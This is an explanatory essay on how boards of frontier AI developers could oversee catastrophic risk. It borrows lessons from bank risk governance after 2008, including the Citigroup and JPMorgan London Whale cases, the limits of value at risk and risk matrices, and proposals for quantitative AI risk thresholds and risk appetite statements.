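# How corporate boards can oversee catastrophic AI risk without reducing it to one number

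## What boards do about risk, and what banks changed after 2008

When a board oversees catastrophic AI risk, its directors monitor the chance that the company's AI models will cause or enable mass harm, either because someone misuses them (to help build a biological weapon, say) or through the models' own actions. This risk arises chiefly at the frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train the strongest models available to the public. Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI train others.

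Directors of these companies have little settled practice of their own to copy, but large banks have more. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators told them to write down how much risk they would accept, set limits, report breaches upwards, and give directors a committee and a senior officer dedicated solely to risk.

### What a board does

A board of directors is a small group, often about ten people, whom the shareholders usually elect. The board appoints the chief executive and can remove them. It approves the company's strategy and main policies, and it oversees the managers who carry them out and run the company. Most directors have other work and meet a handful of times a year, so they know mainly what managers choose to tell them. This is much of the reason overseeing risk is difficult.

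Directors have two general legal duties, which the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, repeats in its principles (Better Regulation, *Principle 1*). The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and act prudently, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interest ahead of their own. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, has been more specific about bank boards. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that a board's core responsibilities include overseeing how the firm carries out its strategy, understanding and overseeing its material risks, and overseeing senior management effectively.

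Boards hand much of the detailed work to committees of their own members. An audit committee deals with the accounts and the auditors, another committee usually sets executives' pay, and a risk committee oversees risk on the full board's behalf. Directors on a committee have time to read a long document and question the person who wrote it, but the full board remains responsible for the result.

Below the board, banks manage risk through "three lines of defense". The first is the business itself, where the people who make loans or trade are responsible for the risks they take. The second is an independent risk function, which measures those risks, sets or monitors limits, and challenges the business. It is led by a chief risk officer (CRO), an executive who does not run the business that takes the risk. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two did their jobs.

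At a frontier AI developer, the first line would be the teams that train, release and sell models. The second would be the people who test models for dangerous abilities and judge the safeguards, provided they do not report to the head of the product they are testing. The third, internal audit, would check that the tests took place as recorded and that nobody loosened the pass criteria afterwards.

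### What the boards missed

Many large banks had risk functions, auditors and board committees before 2008, but official reviews found that these had often failed. The Senior Supervisors Group, a panel of bank regulators from several countries, reported in 2009 that some boards and senior managers had failed to set an acceptable level of risk, measure against it and keep to it. The panel also found that firms had given risk-takers more status and influence than the people meant to check them, and that fragmented computer systems had made it hard to add up exposures across a firm. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress created to investigate the crisis, named failures of governance and risk management at large firms as a key cause. Only six of its ten commissioners endorsed the final report, though three of the four dissenters also blamed managers for piling up housing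 risk.

Citigroup is an example of this failure. Its investment bank built collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pools of mortgage bonds and divided into slices that absorb losses in order. Citigroup kept a large amount of the "super-senior" slices, which are the last to lose money. It had also promised to buy back some other CDO debt at face value if the market dried up.

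On October 15, 2007, Citigroup told the public that it had $13 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. A review sent to its board and the board's audit and risk committee put the figure at $55 billion. In a letter asking the bank's lawyer to explain the gap, the FCIC (2010) broke the larger figure into $13 billion of subprime exposure, $16 billion of super-senior debt and $27 billion of promises to buy paper back. (The rounded parts add up to $56 billion.) The public figure left out the last two categories, which made up more than three-quarters of the total. Citigroup announced the larger figure on November 4, the day its chairman and chief executive, Charles Prince, stepped down.

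Directors had seen the $55 billion by then, but the positions had built up over years. Prince, who chaired the board, did not know about the build-up while it was happening, according to HousingWire's account of his testimony to the FCIC. A departing chief executive has reasons to plead ignorance, so this claim deserves some caution. His next remark is easier to believe because it reflects badly on him. He testified that if someone had told him the bank held $40 billion of top-rated paper on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it "would not in any way have excited my attention".

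Forty billion dollars is 2% of $2 trillion, but it is about a third of the roughly $120 billion of shareholders' equity that Citigroup had at the end of 2006, and equity is what absorbs losses. A prompt report that gave the credit rating and the 2% figure would probably have changed nothing, because both would have made the position look trivial. The FCIC found that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS had all believed their own models and kept the slices that everyone took to be safest. Those models assumed that sound loans elsewhere would offset losses in one region, but borrowers defaulted across the whole country.

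Citigroup wrote down more than $130 billion between mid-2007 and the end of 2009, according to the law review article *Citigroup* (2014). The federal government gave the bank $45 billion in new capital and another $500 billion in guarantees and other support, more than it gave any other bank.

### The reforms and where they stand

Four sets of rules and principles relevant to boards appeared after 2008. Two are American law or close to it, and two are international texts with no legal force of their own.

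The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was the main American response to the crisis. Section 165 ordered the Federal Reserve to impose stricter standards on large bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, and the Federal Reserve did so through Regulation YY. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the boards of the larger companies must have an independent risk committee with a written charter. Risk must be the committee's "sole and exclusive function", which would rule out a combined audit and risk committee like Citigroup's. The committee reports directly to the full board and must receive a report from the chief risk officer (CRO) at least every quarter. The CRO reports to both the committee and the chief executive.

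The OCC began pressing its "heightened standards" informally on large banks in 2010 and adopted them as formal guidelines in 2014. A bank subject to them should have a written risk framework built on the three lines, a statement of its risk appetite (the amount and kinds of risk the board has agreed in advance to accept), limits for its business units, and a procedure for breaches that specifies who must be told and when. The board should include at least two independent directors, train them, and assess itself every year. It should also "question, challenge, and when necessary, oppose" management. Although the OCC calls these guidelines, it can demand a plan from a bank that falls short and enforce the plan by order.

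The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, published principles on risk appetite in 2013. They cover the framework, the written statement, the limits and the division of work between directors and managers. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) replaced guidance from 2010. National authorities apply its 13 principles as they see fit, according to the summary in *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* (2023) from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee.

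| Text | Date | Firms covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, section 165 | 2010 | Bank holding companies with assets of $50 billion or more at first; $250 billion since 2018, or $100 billion where the Federal Reserve chooses | Statute in force, narrowed |
| Regulation YY, risk committee rules | 2014, revised 2019 | US bank holding companies and foreign banks from $50 billion | In force; the Federal Reserve plans to raise its size thresholds |
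| OCC heightened standards | 2014 | National banks from $50 billion | In force, with a proposal to exempt most of them |
| FSB risk appetite principles | 2013 | Systemically important financial firms, with wider relevance | Not binding |
| Basel Committee governance principles | 2015 | Banks generally | Current; binding only where national rules adopt them |

The 2018 Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the main threshold in section 165 from $50 billion to $250 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's account in the Federal Register (2026). It loosened the board rules less than the others. It raised the threshold for a mandatory risk committee at listed companies from $10 billion to $50 billion, which released many mid-sized banks from the requirement. But a bank with $60 billion of assets needed a chief risk officer before the law changed (Code of Federal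 Regulations, 2017), and it still needs one today. eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards (Regulation YY)*, the government's running text of the rules, still has a separate part on risk committees for companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets. eCFR's *Risk Committee Requirement for Foreign Banking Organizations* covers foreign banks in the same range.

In December 2025 the OCC proposed to apply its heightened standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets. That would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, and the number of banking groups they belong to from 31 to five. The agency called the standards extremely prescriptive and argued that directors of the exempted banks would have more time for their core work. It could still apply the standards to a smaller bank whose operations are unusually complex or risky, but it expects to do so only in extraordinary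 circumstances. It also asked the public whether it should rescind the standards altogether. OCC (2026), the agency's list of the year's final rules, includes no final version of the proposal as of September 1. It does include the OCC's April repeal of related guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from severe stress.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, is restructuring bank supervision and plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, according to Berry's October report, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (2026). By December 1 the Federal Reserve was still developing the proposal, which would also adjust the dollar thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Banks have lobbied for the change, and two of their associations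 called it "urgently necessary" in a letter described in the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026). The Federal Reserve cannot raise the $50 billion floor for listed companies' risk committees on its own, because Congress set it by statute. A House committee has passed a bill to index the thresholds to economic growth, according to a February *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026).

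Under new standards from the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, examiners are to focus on material financial risks rather than process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. The argument for the change is that supervisors had come to inspect banks' committees and paperwork instead of their financial condition. Jeremy Newell, a banking lawyer quoted by the OCC, made this complaint to Congress in 2023 after a run of bank failures.

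None of these texts applies to AI developers, but the regulators' retreat from them bears on what a developer's board should borrow. The regulators' stated objection is the burden on smaller banks, and even the OCC's proposal keeps the standards for the few firms whose failure would hurt everyone. A frontier AI developer belongs in that group because of the harm its models could do, whatever the size of its balance sheet. Newell's complaint is harder to dismiss. A bank examiner who distrusts the paperwork can check the loans, but at an AI developer the only comparable evidence of catastrophic risk comes from tests of its models and safeguards. A board that copied the committees and documents without the tests would therefore know very little about that risk.

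### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Banks make thousands of loans, and some go bad every month, so their risk managers can compare forecasts with actual losses. The loss history can mislead, as it did with housing, but it reveals ordinary errors. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose, using an invented number, that developers have released 30 frontier models without disaster. If each release had carried a probability *p* of catastrophe, the chance of seeing none in 30 would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which stays above 5% for every *p* up to about 9.5%. So 30 clean releases cannot rule out, at the usual 95% level of confidence, a risk of nearly one in ten per release. The evidence is weaker still because the calculation treats all releases as alike, while each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

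The second difference is who gets hurt. Bank failures hurt outsiders too, and taxpayers backed Citigroup, but a bank's shareholders lose first and the losses bear some relation to the bank's size. The harm from an AI catastrophe could be many times what the developer is worth. In another invented example, a developer worth $500 billion can earn an extra $20 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm to the public. In a real case, nobody could supply that probability. The shareholders can lose at most the company, so their expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, and they appear to come out $15 billion ahead. Counting everyone, the expected loss is $50 billion, so the release has an expected net loss of $30 billion. A board that looked only after shareholders' money could approve it in good faith.

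Finally, banks must fund part of their business with their owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when loans go bad so that depositors are still paid in full. A supervisor unsure how risky a bank is can require it to have more capital. Capital also gives a rough dollar value for a bank's risk capacity, the most risk it could bear before it fails or breaks its obligations. And financial losses can sometimes be recovered afterwards, as when the government eventually got its $45 billion back from Citigroup, with a profit. No reserve held by an AI developer could make up for deaths in an engineered epidemic. The closest substitute its board can control is a safety margin, which means stopping or adding safeguards while a model still falls well short of the ability that would make it dangerous.

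## What one risk number hides from a board

A board that wants a safety margin needs to know how close the company's models are to causing serious harm, and busy managers will be tempted to answer with one figure. Banks have reported risk this way for decades. In the early 1990s Dennis Weatherstone, J.P. Morgan's chairman, asked for a one-page summary of the bank's risk at 4:15 every afternoon. His staff built it around value at risk (VaR), the loss a bank has a stated probability of not exceeding over a stated period. J.P. Morgan published its method in 1994, and other banks adopted it.

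### Two portfolios with the same value at risk

To define VaR exactly, let L be the loss over the period and α the confidence level, such as 99%. Then:

VaR_α = the smallest amount x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α

A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million therefore means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on at most one day in a hundred. It puts no ceiling on the loss on that day. Expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst cases, fills this gap by averaging VaR over every confidence level from α up to 100%:

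ES_α = (1 / (1 − α)) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from α to 1

Expected shortfall at 99% is the average loss over the worst 1% of days. The two portfolios below use invented numbers to show how far the measures can diverge.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with no loss | 98% | 98% |
| Days with a $10 million loss | 2% | 1.5% |
| Days with a $1 billion loss | none | 0.5% |
| 99% VaR | $10 million | $10 million |
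| 99% expected shortfall | $10 million | $505 million |

Both portfolios lose money on 2% of days, and neither loses more than $10 million on more than 1% of days, so both have a 99% VaR of $10 million. Their expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 1% of days, differs. In portfolio A, every one of those days brings a $10 million loss, so the expected shortfall is also $10 million. In portfolio B, half of those days bring a $1 billion loss and half a $10 million loss, so the expected shortfall is 0.5 × $1,000 million + 0.5 × $10 million = $505 million. Portfolio B loses $1 billion on one trading day in 200, or slightly more than once a year, and its VaR would still be $10 million if that loss were $1 trillion.

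The figure also depends heavily on the confidence level. Portfolio B's VaR is still $10 million at 99.5%, but it jumps to $1 billion at 99.6%. A board also can't safely add up VaRs from different units. Suppose two loans each have an independent 0.7% chance of losing $10 million. Each has a 99% VaR of zero, because its chance of loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one fails is about 1.4%, so the pair has a 99% VaR of $10 million. Expected shortfall does not have this flaw. It is $7 million for each loan and about $10 million for the pair.

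Partly for these reasons, the Basel Committee replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its 2016 standards for trading risk. But a good estimate of expected shortfall depends on information about the worst days, which are rare. Portfolio B has about a 29% chance (0.995²⁵⁰) of going a full year of 250 trading days without a billion-dollar loss. Staff who estimated its expected shortfall from such a year would get at most $10 million and see no difference between the two portfolios.

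### The London Whale

Weatherstone's bank, by then part of JPMorgan Chase, lost more than $6 billion in 2012 while managers were watching its VaR. A task force of the bank's managers investigated the loss and published its report in January 2013, and the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its own that March.

The loss came from the chief investment office, which invested the roughly $350 billion in deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts, and the bank described these trades as a hedge. At the end of 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital regulators require. Selling the derivatives would have been expensive, so traders in London bought more contracts that were supposed to offset the ones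 they had. According to the Senate investigators, the portfolio's net face value tripled from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale.

JPMorgan calculated value at risk (VaR) over one day at 95% confidence, so it expected to lose more than the VaR figure on about one day in 20. Its Chief Investment Office had a VaR limit of $95 million. In mid-January 2012 the office exceeded that limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days in a row. The notice to Jamie Dimon, the chairman and chief executive, mentioned that a new VaR model would soon bring the office's figure down. Dimon approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The new model took effect at the end of the month and cut the office's VaR for January 27 from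 $132 million to $66 million for the same positions.

Some of the drop was a mistake. Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses* reported the task force's findings that the London specialist who developed the model had never built one of this kind and lacked support, and that the bank's review of it was not rigorous enough. Staff ran the model by copying data between Excel spreadsheets, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. If a rate rises from 90 to 110, for example, the change of 20 is 20% of the average (100) but only 10% of the sum (200). The task force concluded that the error probably halved the volatility in the calculation.

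VaR was only one of the office's risk measures, and the others were getting worse. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's limits and warning levels between January and April. One limit capped how much the portfolio could gain or lose if credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The office exceeded it by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April, but staff treated such limits as out of date and kept trading. In late February another measure, which regulators required for portfolios of this kind, put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion. A risk manager in the office wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The eventual loss was within about $100 million of that estimate. The match was partly luck, since the measure described an extreme year and was not a forecast, but it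 was a far better warning than a VaR of $66 million.

On April 13 Dimon dismissed press reports about the trades as a "tempest in a teapot", and the bank reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. On May 10 it announced losses of about $2 billion, went back to the old model and corrected the average to $129 million. The loss passed $6.2 billion within the first nine months of the year, and in 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses*, written in the summer of 2012, raised concerns that VaR models may not capture the real risks and that the switch of models may have left investors poorly informed. The switch was the worse problem for anyone overseeing the office, since even a crude measure can give a warning if nobody changes it just as the risk rises.

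The directors heard very little of this in time. The board's later review committee found that staff had not raised the dangers with the board's risk committee "as they should have". In July 2012, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) had already called the office's escalation "poor". Dimon told senators that the London unit had misinformed senior managers, and that it was unrealistic to expect the risk committee to catch such a problem. "To the extent that we were misinformed, we were misinforming them," he said, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). The magazine doubted that the committee could have caught it anyway. Its three members were the president of a natural history museum, the chief executive of a manufacturing company and an investor who had last worked on Wall Street in 1985.

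The committee's lack of banking experience probably mattered less than the information it received. A director who saw only the VaR in February would have concluded that the office had halved its risk, in a quarter when its portfolio tripled. The director did not need to understand derivatives to ask why the figure had fallen, provided somebody had told them that the model had changed. The board accepted this afterwards, and JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) lists among its changes more systematic reports to the risk committee on model approvals, significant limits and how managers responded to breaches.

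### Averaging experts, colours and scores

A frontier AI developer has no daily record of losses from which to calculate a VaR, so any probability of catastrophe its board receives will rest mostly on people's judgment. Usually several people will have given estimates, and someone will have to combine them.

Suppose three assessors each put the chance of a catastrophe from a new model at 0.1% a year. Three others, assessing a different model, say 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.289%. These invented numbers average 0.1% in both groups. If the first three worked separately from good evidence, the directors can take 0.1% as the group's view and decide whether to accept that risk. (If all three had read the same memo, their agreement is much weaker evidence.) The second group has no common view, and none of its members believes the 0.1% that the board would read. Its highest estimate is 289 times its lowest.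 The assessor who gave the highest may have seen a test result that the others missed, or may have misread the question. The directors should find out which before they approve anything, and that might take only an hour's conversation.

The choice of average also changes the figure. The second group's median is 0.01%, and its geometric mean (the cube root of the three numbers' product) is about 0.014%. Statisticians have reasonable arguments for each method. By switching averages, a manager who wanted a lower figure could therefore cut it by a factor of seven to ten without changing any estimate.

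In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and forecasters with outstanding records spent months debating threats to humanity. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median top forecaster put it at 0.38%. Their arguments did little to close the gap. A board given only a single figure between the two would not learn that informed people differ about eightfold and do not easily persuade each other.

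Colours are easier to read than probabilities, but averaging them can lead to worse mistakes. Suppose a dashboard rates ten threat pathways, each a specific route from a model to catastrophic harm. Nine are green and one, help with biological weapons, is red. If green counts as 1, amber as 2 and red as 3, the average is 1.2, which rounds to green. If each green pathway carries a 0.001% yearly chance of catastrophe and the red one carries 1% (also invented numbers), the red pathway accounts for about 99% of the total risk, yet the overall rating is green. The average also depends on the scores the company chooses, which the colours don't determine. With scores of 1, 10 and 100, the same ten ratings would average 10.9, just past amber.

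Using the worst colour as the headline avoids this, and for a board it is the safer rule. But at a company with many pathways, something will nearly always be red, and directors will get used to it. They are better off with the ten ratings listed separately and the reason for the red one beside it.

Many companies assign their colours using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because many different hazards fall into the same cell. A matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

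In one of Cox's examples, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a risk matrix divides each scale at one half. Hazards high on both scales are red, hazards low on both are green, and the rest are yellow. Suppose more severe hazards are less likely, with likelihood equal to 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is yellow, and its risk, likelihood times severity, is 0.035. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales is green, but its risk is 0.141, about four times as large. Every green hazard here has a higher risk than every yellow one, so managers who used the matrix to decide what to fix first would do worse than if they picked at random.

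Cox's condition fits catastrophic AI risk well, since the worst outcomes are generally thought to be the least likely. Another problem with matrices is that the top severity category has no upper limit. If it begins at 1,000 deaths, an accident that kills 1,000 people and a pandemic that kills ten million fall into the same category.

### The case for numbers

Numbers are still useful to a board, because words can hide just as much. In 1951 American intelligence officials warned that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate at the CIA, later asked colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Directors who read "the risk remains low" can't tell what odds the writer had in mind either, and a percentage would at least show them what they disagree about.

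*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, makes the fullest case for putting a number on the risk a developer will accept. It argues that a developer that states no risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and that outsiders cannot see what that tolerance is. When the paper came out in February 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set one. The paper would eventually like tolerance expressed as probability and severity per unit of time, but for now it accepts a probability attached to a scenario described in words. Its example is a cap of 10% a year on the chance that a language model helps somebody damage critical infrastructure.

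Anyone can check a numerical risk limit with arithmetic. A 10% yearly chance of enabling catastrophic damage adds up to about 41% over five years (1 − 0.9⁵). If six developers each ran that full 10% risk independently, the chance that at least one of them would enable such damage in a single year would be about 47%. Most people would call that far too high, but they couldn't make the same objection to a promise to keep risks "acceptable", because it contains no number.

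The aviation threshold that Campos and colleagues cite as a model is much stricter. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects a catastrophic failure to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. According to European guidance on the equivalent rule, serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. That gave an allowance of one in ten million hours for all system failures together. Engineers assumed that an airliner had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance by 100. The billion-hour figure therefore applies to each type of failure, and it is based on an accident record that AI developers do not have. Dividing a total allowance among types of failure is still worth copying. If a developer allowed each of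 ten threat pathways a 0.1% chance a year, it would be accepting about 1% a year in total, and the board should know that before it approves the ten allowances one at a time.

Even a well-founded threshold can lose information if it multiplies probability by severity. A 1% chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, but few people would treat them alike. Some safety regulators consider probability and severity separately. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has treated an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability is above one in 5,000 a year. A developer could set several such limits, with lower permitted probabilities for higher death tolls.

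### What the AI risk models estimate

Researchers have begun to produce the estimates such thresholds require. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records about human-caused epidemics, whether deliberate or accidental. The median specialist put the annual chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The specialists' median estimate was 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and 0.4% if AI companies then added strong safeguards and governments required suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

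These figures could help a board a great deal. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and the specialists thought that known measures could prevent most of them. But the same study also gives a board reason to be cautious about the specialists' forecasts. Most of them did not expect AI to pass the virology test until after 2030, and OpenAI's o3 had already done so in 2025. They may have judged the consequences of a capability better than its timing, but this can't be confirmed because no such epidemic has happened. Each figure is also a median, so half of the specialists gave a higher one.

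SaferAI researchers took a more mechanical approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025. They built nine models of cyberattacks, split each attack into steps, and estimated for each model how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts made some of the estimates and language models playing experts made the rest, both starting from AI systems' scores on standard hacking tests. The researchers then ran many simulations to combine the estimates into a range of possible damage. They found that AI helps attackers in several ways, and that the main one depends on the kind of attack.

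That finding is probably more dependable than any total in dollars, because the total carries the uncertainty of every step in the calculation. Suppose a model multiplies four quantities, each known only to within a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of nine either way, so the top of the range is 81 times the bottom. If the errors all run in the same direction, perhaps because every expert underrates what AI can do, the product could be off by a factor of 81 either way. A board whose threshold lies inside such a range cannot tell from the model whether the company has crossed it.

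*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the field's "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" to the speed of technical change, and lists estimating severity and likelihood among the areas with open problems. It also notes that the general international standard on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, while safety standards define it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A developer using the general definition could report a lower risk number because it had bought more insurance, even if the danger to people outside the company had not changed.

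Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung took a middle position in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that later models have not overturned. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. But risk is harder to measure reliably. So they recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They would give risk estimates a more direct role in decisions if the estimates became more reliable.

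A board should not give high and low risk estimates equal weight. If even the low end of an estimate's range exceeds the risk the board has agreed to accept, that is enough reason to hold back a release, because a needless delay does far less harm than a catastrophe. A low estimate should never be enough to approve a release, because the modellers may have left out a pathway or trusted a weak test. This rule gives staff who want to release an AI model a reason to produce low estimates, just as JPMorgan's traders had every reason to welcome a new model that halved their reported value at risk. The best protection is to keep running the old method for a while whenever staff adopt a new one, and to give directors both results. At JPMorgan, directors would have seen two figures for the same positions on the same day, $132 million and $66 million, and even one with no background in finance could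 have asked why they differed.

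## Writing down how much risk the company will accept

A director who saw both of JPMorgan's figures would still have needed to know what figure was too high. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) explain how a bank can set that limit in advance.

### From capacity to limits

A bank's risk appetite must stay within its risk capacity, which depends on its present resources, capital rules and obligations to depositors, investors and others. Risk limits divide this appetite among business units, types of risk and concentrations, such as loans to one industry. The risk profile is an assessment of the bank's risk on a given day, before and after accounting for protections such as collateral.

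Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank could lose $10 billion before falling below the capital its regulator requires. This is its risk capacity. Its board sets a lower risk appetite of $6 billion for losses in a severe recession, and divides that into limits of $2 billion for mortgages, $3 billion for business loans and $1 billion for trading. In March the risk staff estimate that such a recession would cost the bank $5.2 billion, including $2.4 billion from mortgages. The total is within both the bank's appetite and its capacity, but the mortgage unit has exceeded its limit and its head has to explain why.

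In practice, limits don't add up this neatly, because one unit's positions can offset another's. The Institute of International Finance, a trade association of large financial firms, made this point in *IIF Response to FSB’s Principles for Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (Portilla, 2013), its comments on a Financial Stability Board draft. If a bank's trading desk holds contracts that gain when mortgages default, cutting the desk's limit to make room for more mortgages raises the bank's total risk both by adding mortgages and by reducing its protection against defaults.

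The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer draft the risk appetite statement, the board approves it, and the three executives then turn it into limits. The heads of business units must not interfere with the chief risk officer, who promptly tells the board and the chief executive of any breach that could push the company past its overall risk appetite. Some boards had only "received" or "noted" a statement that managers approved. The Financial Stability Board observed that directors who approved the statement themselves tended to understand it better. It advised supervisors to check board minutes for signs that directors had rubber-stamped the statement.

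The draft also had directors decide what to do about each breach. Portilla objected that a board meets only periodically and cannot manage daily risks. In the final text, directors discuss breaches and make sure managers act on them. This division of work is sensible for an AI developer too, as long as its directors hear about breaches.

### Risks that have no unit

Banks can state possible loan losses in dollars, but bribery, money laundering and reputational damage have no natural unit. For these risks, the Financial Stability Board wants banks to write down why they take or avoid the risk and to set a boundary or indicator that staff can monitor. For example, one chief risk officer's bank declares zero appetite for losses from staff misconduct. It then sets a maximum for the year, tracks reportable complaints relative to the number of accounts, and expects the trend to improve.

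That example comes from Tapestry Networks (2013), a firm that convenes discussions among directors. It spent a year interviewing almost 40 outside directors and risk executives from 20 global banks, along with 25 regulators and supervisors, and sent the results to the consultation. The bankers disagreed about whether to start from capital and earnings or from a description of the kind of bank they wanted to run. One supervisor had seen banks walk away from deals because of a written principle. But another, who had read many of the largest banks' statements, had seen only one bank do a decent job.

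Some banks gave their boards as many as 200 measures, though most aimed for about ten. Executives also distrusted figures for things that nobody could measure. One said that a number for operational risk, the risk of failed processes and human error, draws attention away from everything else and creates "the fiction of control". Another thought it self-deception for a bank to say it allowed no reputational risk, since mistakes happen anyway. His bank preferred to say that it tolerated some and to focus on triggers and controls. One chief risk officer admitted that the budget had come first and the risk appetite afterwards.

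An AI developer could easily repeat these mistakes. Any developer can truthfully declare zero appetite for catastrophe without ruling out any decision. The budget problem may be worse, because a developer's budget depends on release dates. If the budget already includes revenue from a spring launch, managers will be tempted to propose limits that the spring model can meet. A board can avoid this by approving the limits before it sees the schedule.

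### Whose capacity, and whose appetite

If money measured a developer's capacity to take on risk, as capital does for a bank, Anthropic would have a great deal of capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the company's funds on hand at $131 billion. By that measure, Anthropic could justify a more dangerous model by raising more money, although the people it endangered would never have agreed to the risk.

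The banks' final definition of capacity also includes a firm's expertise and computer systems, which is more useful here. Portilla had complained that the draft tied capacity too closely to capital and liquidity, when expertise and systems are often the real limits. A bank whose staff do not understand a product has little capacity for its risks, however much capital it holds. On this reading, an AI developer's capacity is the most dangerous ability that its safeguards can contain and its tests can check. The developer can know this limit at least roughly, and can't raise it by selling shares.

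A bank's directors can fairly decide how much its shareholders may lose, because the shareholders chose to invest and usually elect the directors. But nobody elected an AI developer's directors to decide how large a risk of an epidemic the public should run. Campos and colleagues would therefore leave the choice of risk appetite to regulators acting through a democratic process. Until regulators make that choice, Campos and colleagues want developers to state an acceptable level of risk themselves, consult the public, and justify any significant departure from what other dangerous industries allow.

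Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, proposes that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Under the proposal, this could be done through national regulation, which countries should try to harmonize. In the shorter run, standards organizations and auditors could do it by agreement with the companies. But Anthropic also says that no well-established organizations yet exist even to review its own risk reports.

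Government control has its own drawback. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a persistent critic of Anthropic's policy, acknowledged that a government that could veto any model's release would have "limitless leverage" over the developer (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written soon after a Pentagon pressure campaign against Anthropic). Still, a regulator can bind every developer at once, which no board can do.

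In banking, regulators set minimum capital requirements, and each board decides how much risk to accept within them. An AI developer's board can prepare for the same arrangement by writing and publishing its own ceiling on risk now, and letting outside standards lower that ceiling but never raise it. The public would not have consented to the ceiling, but could see it and object.

### Pairing a danger with a safeguard

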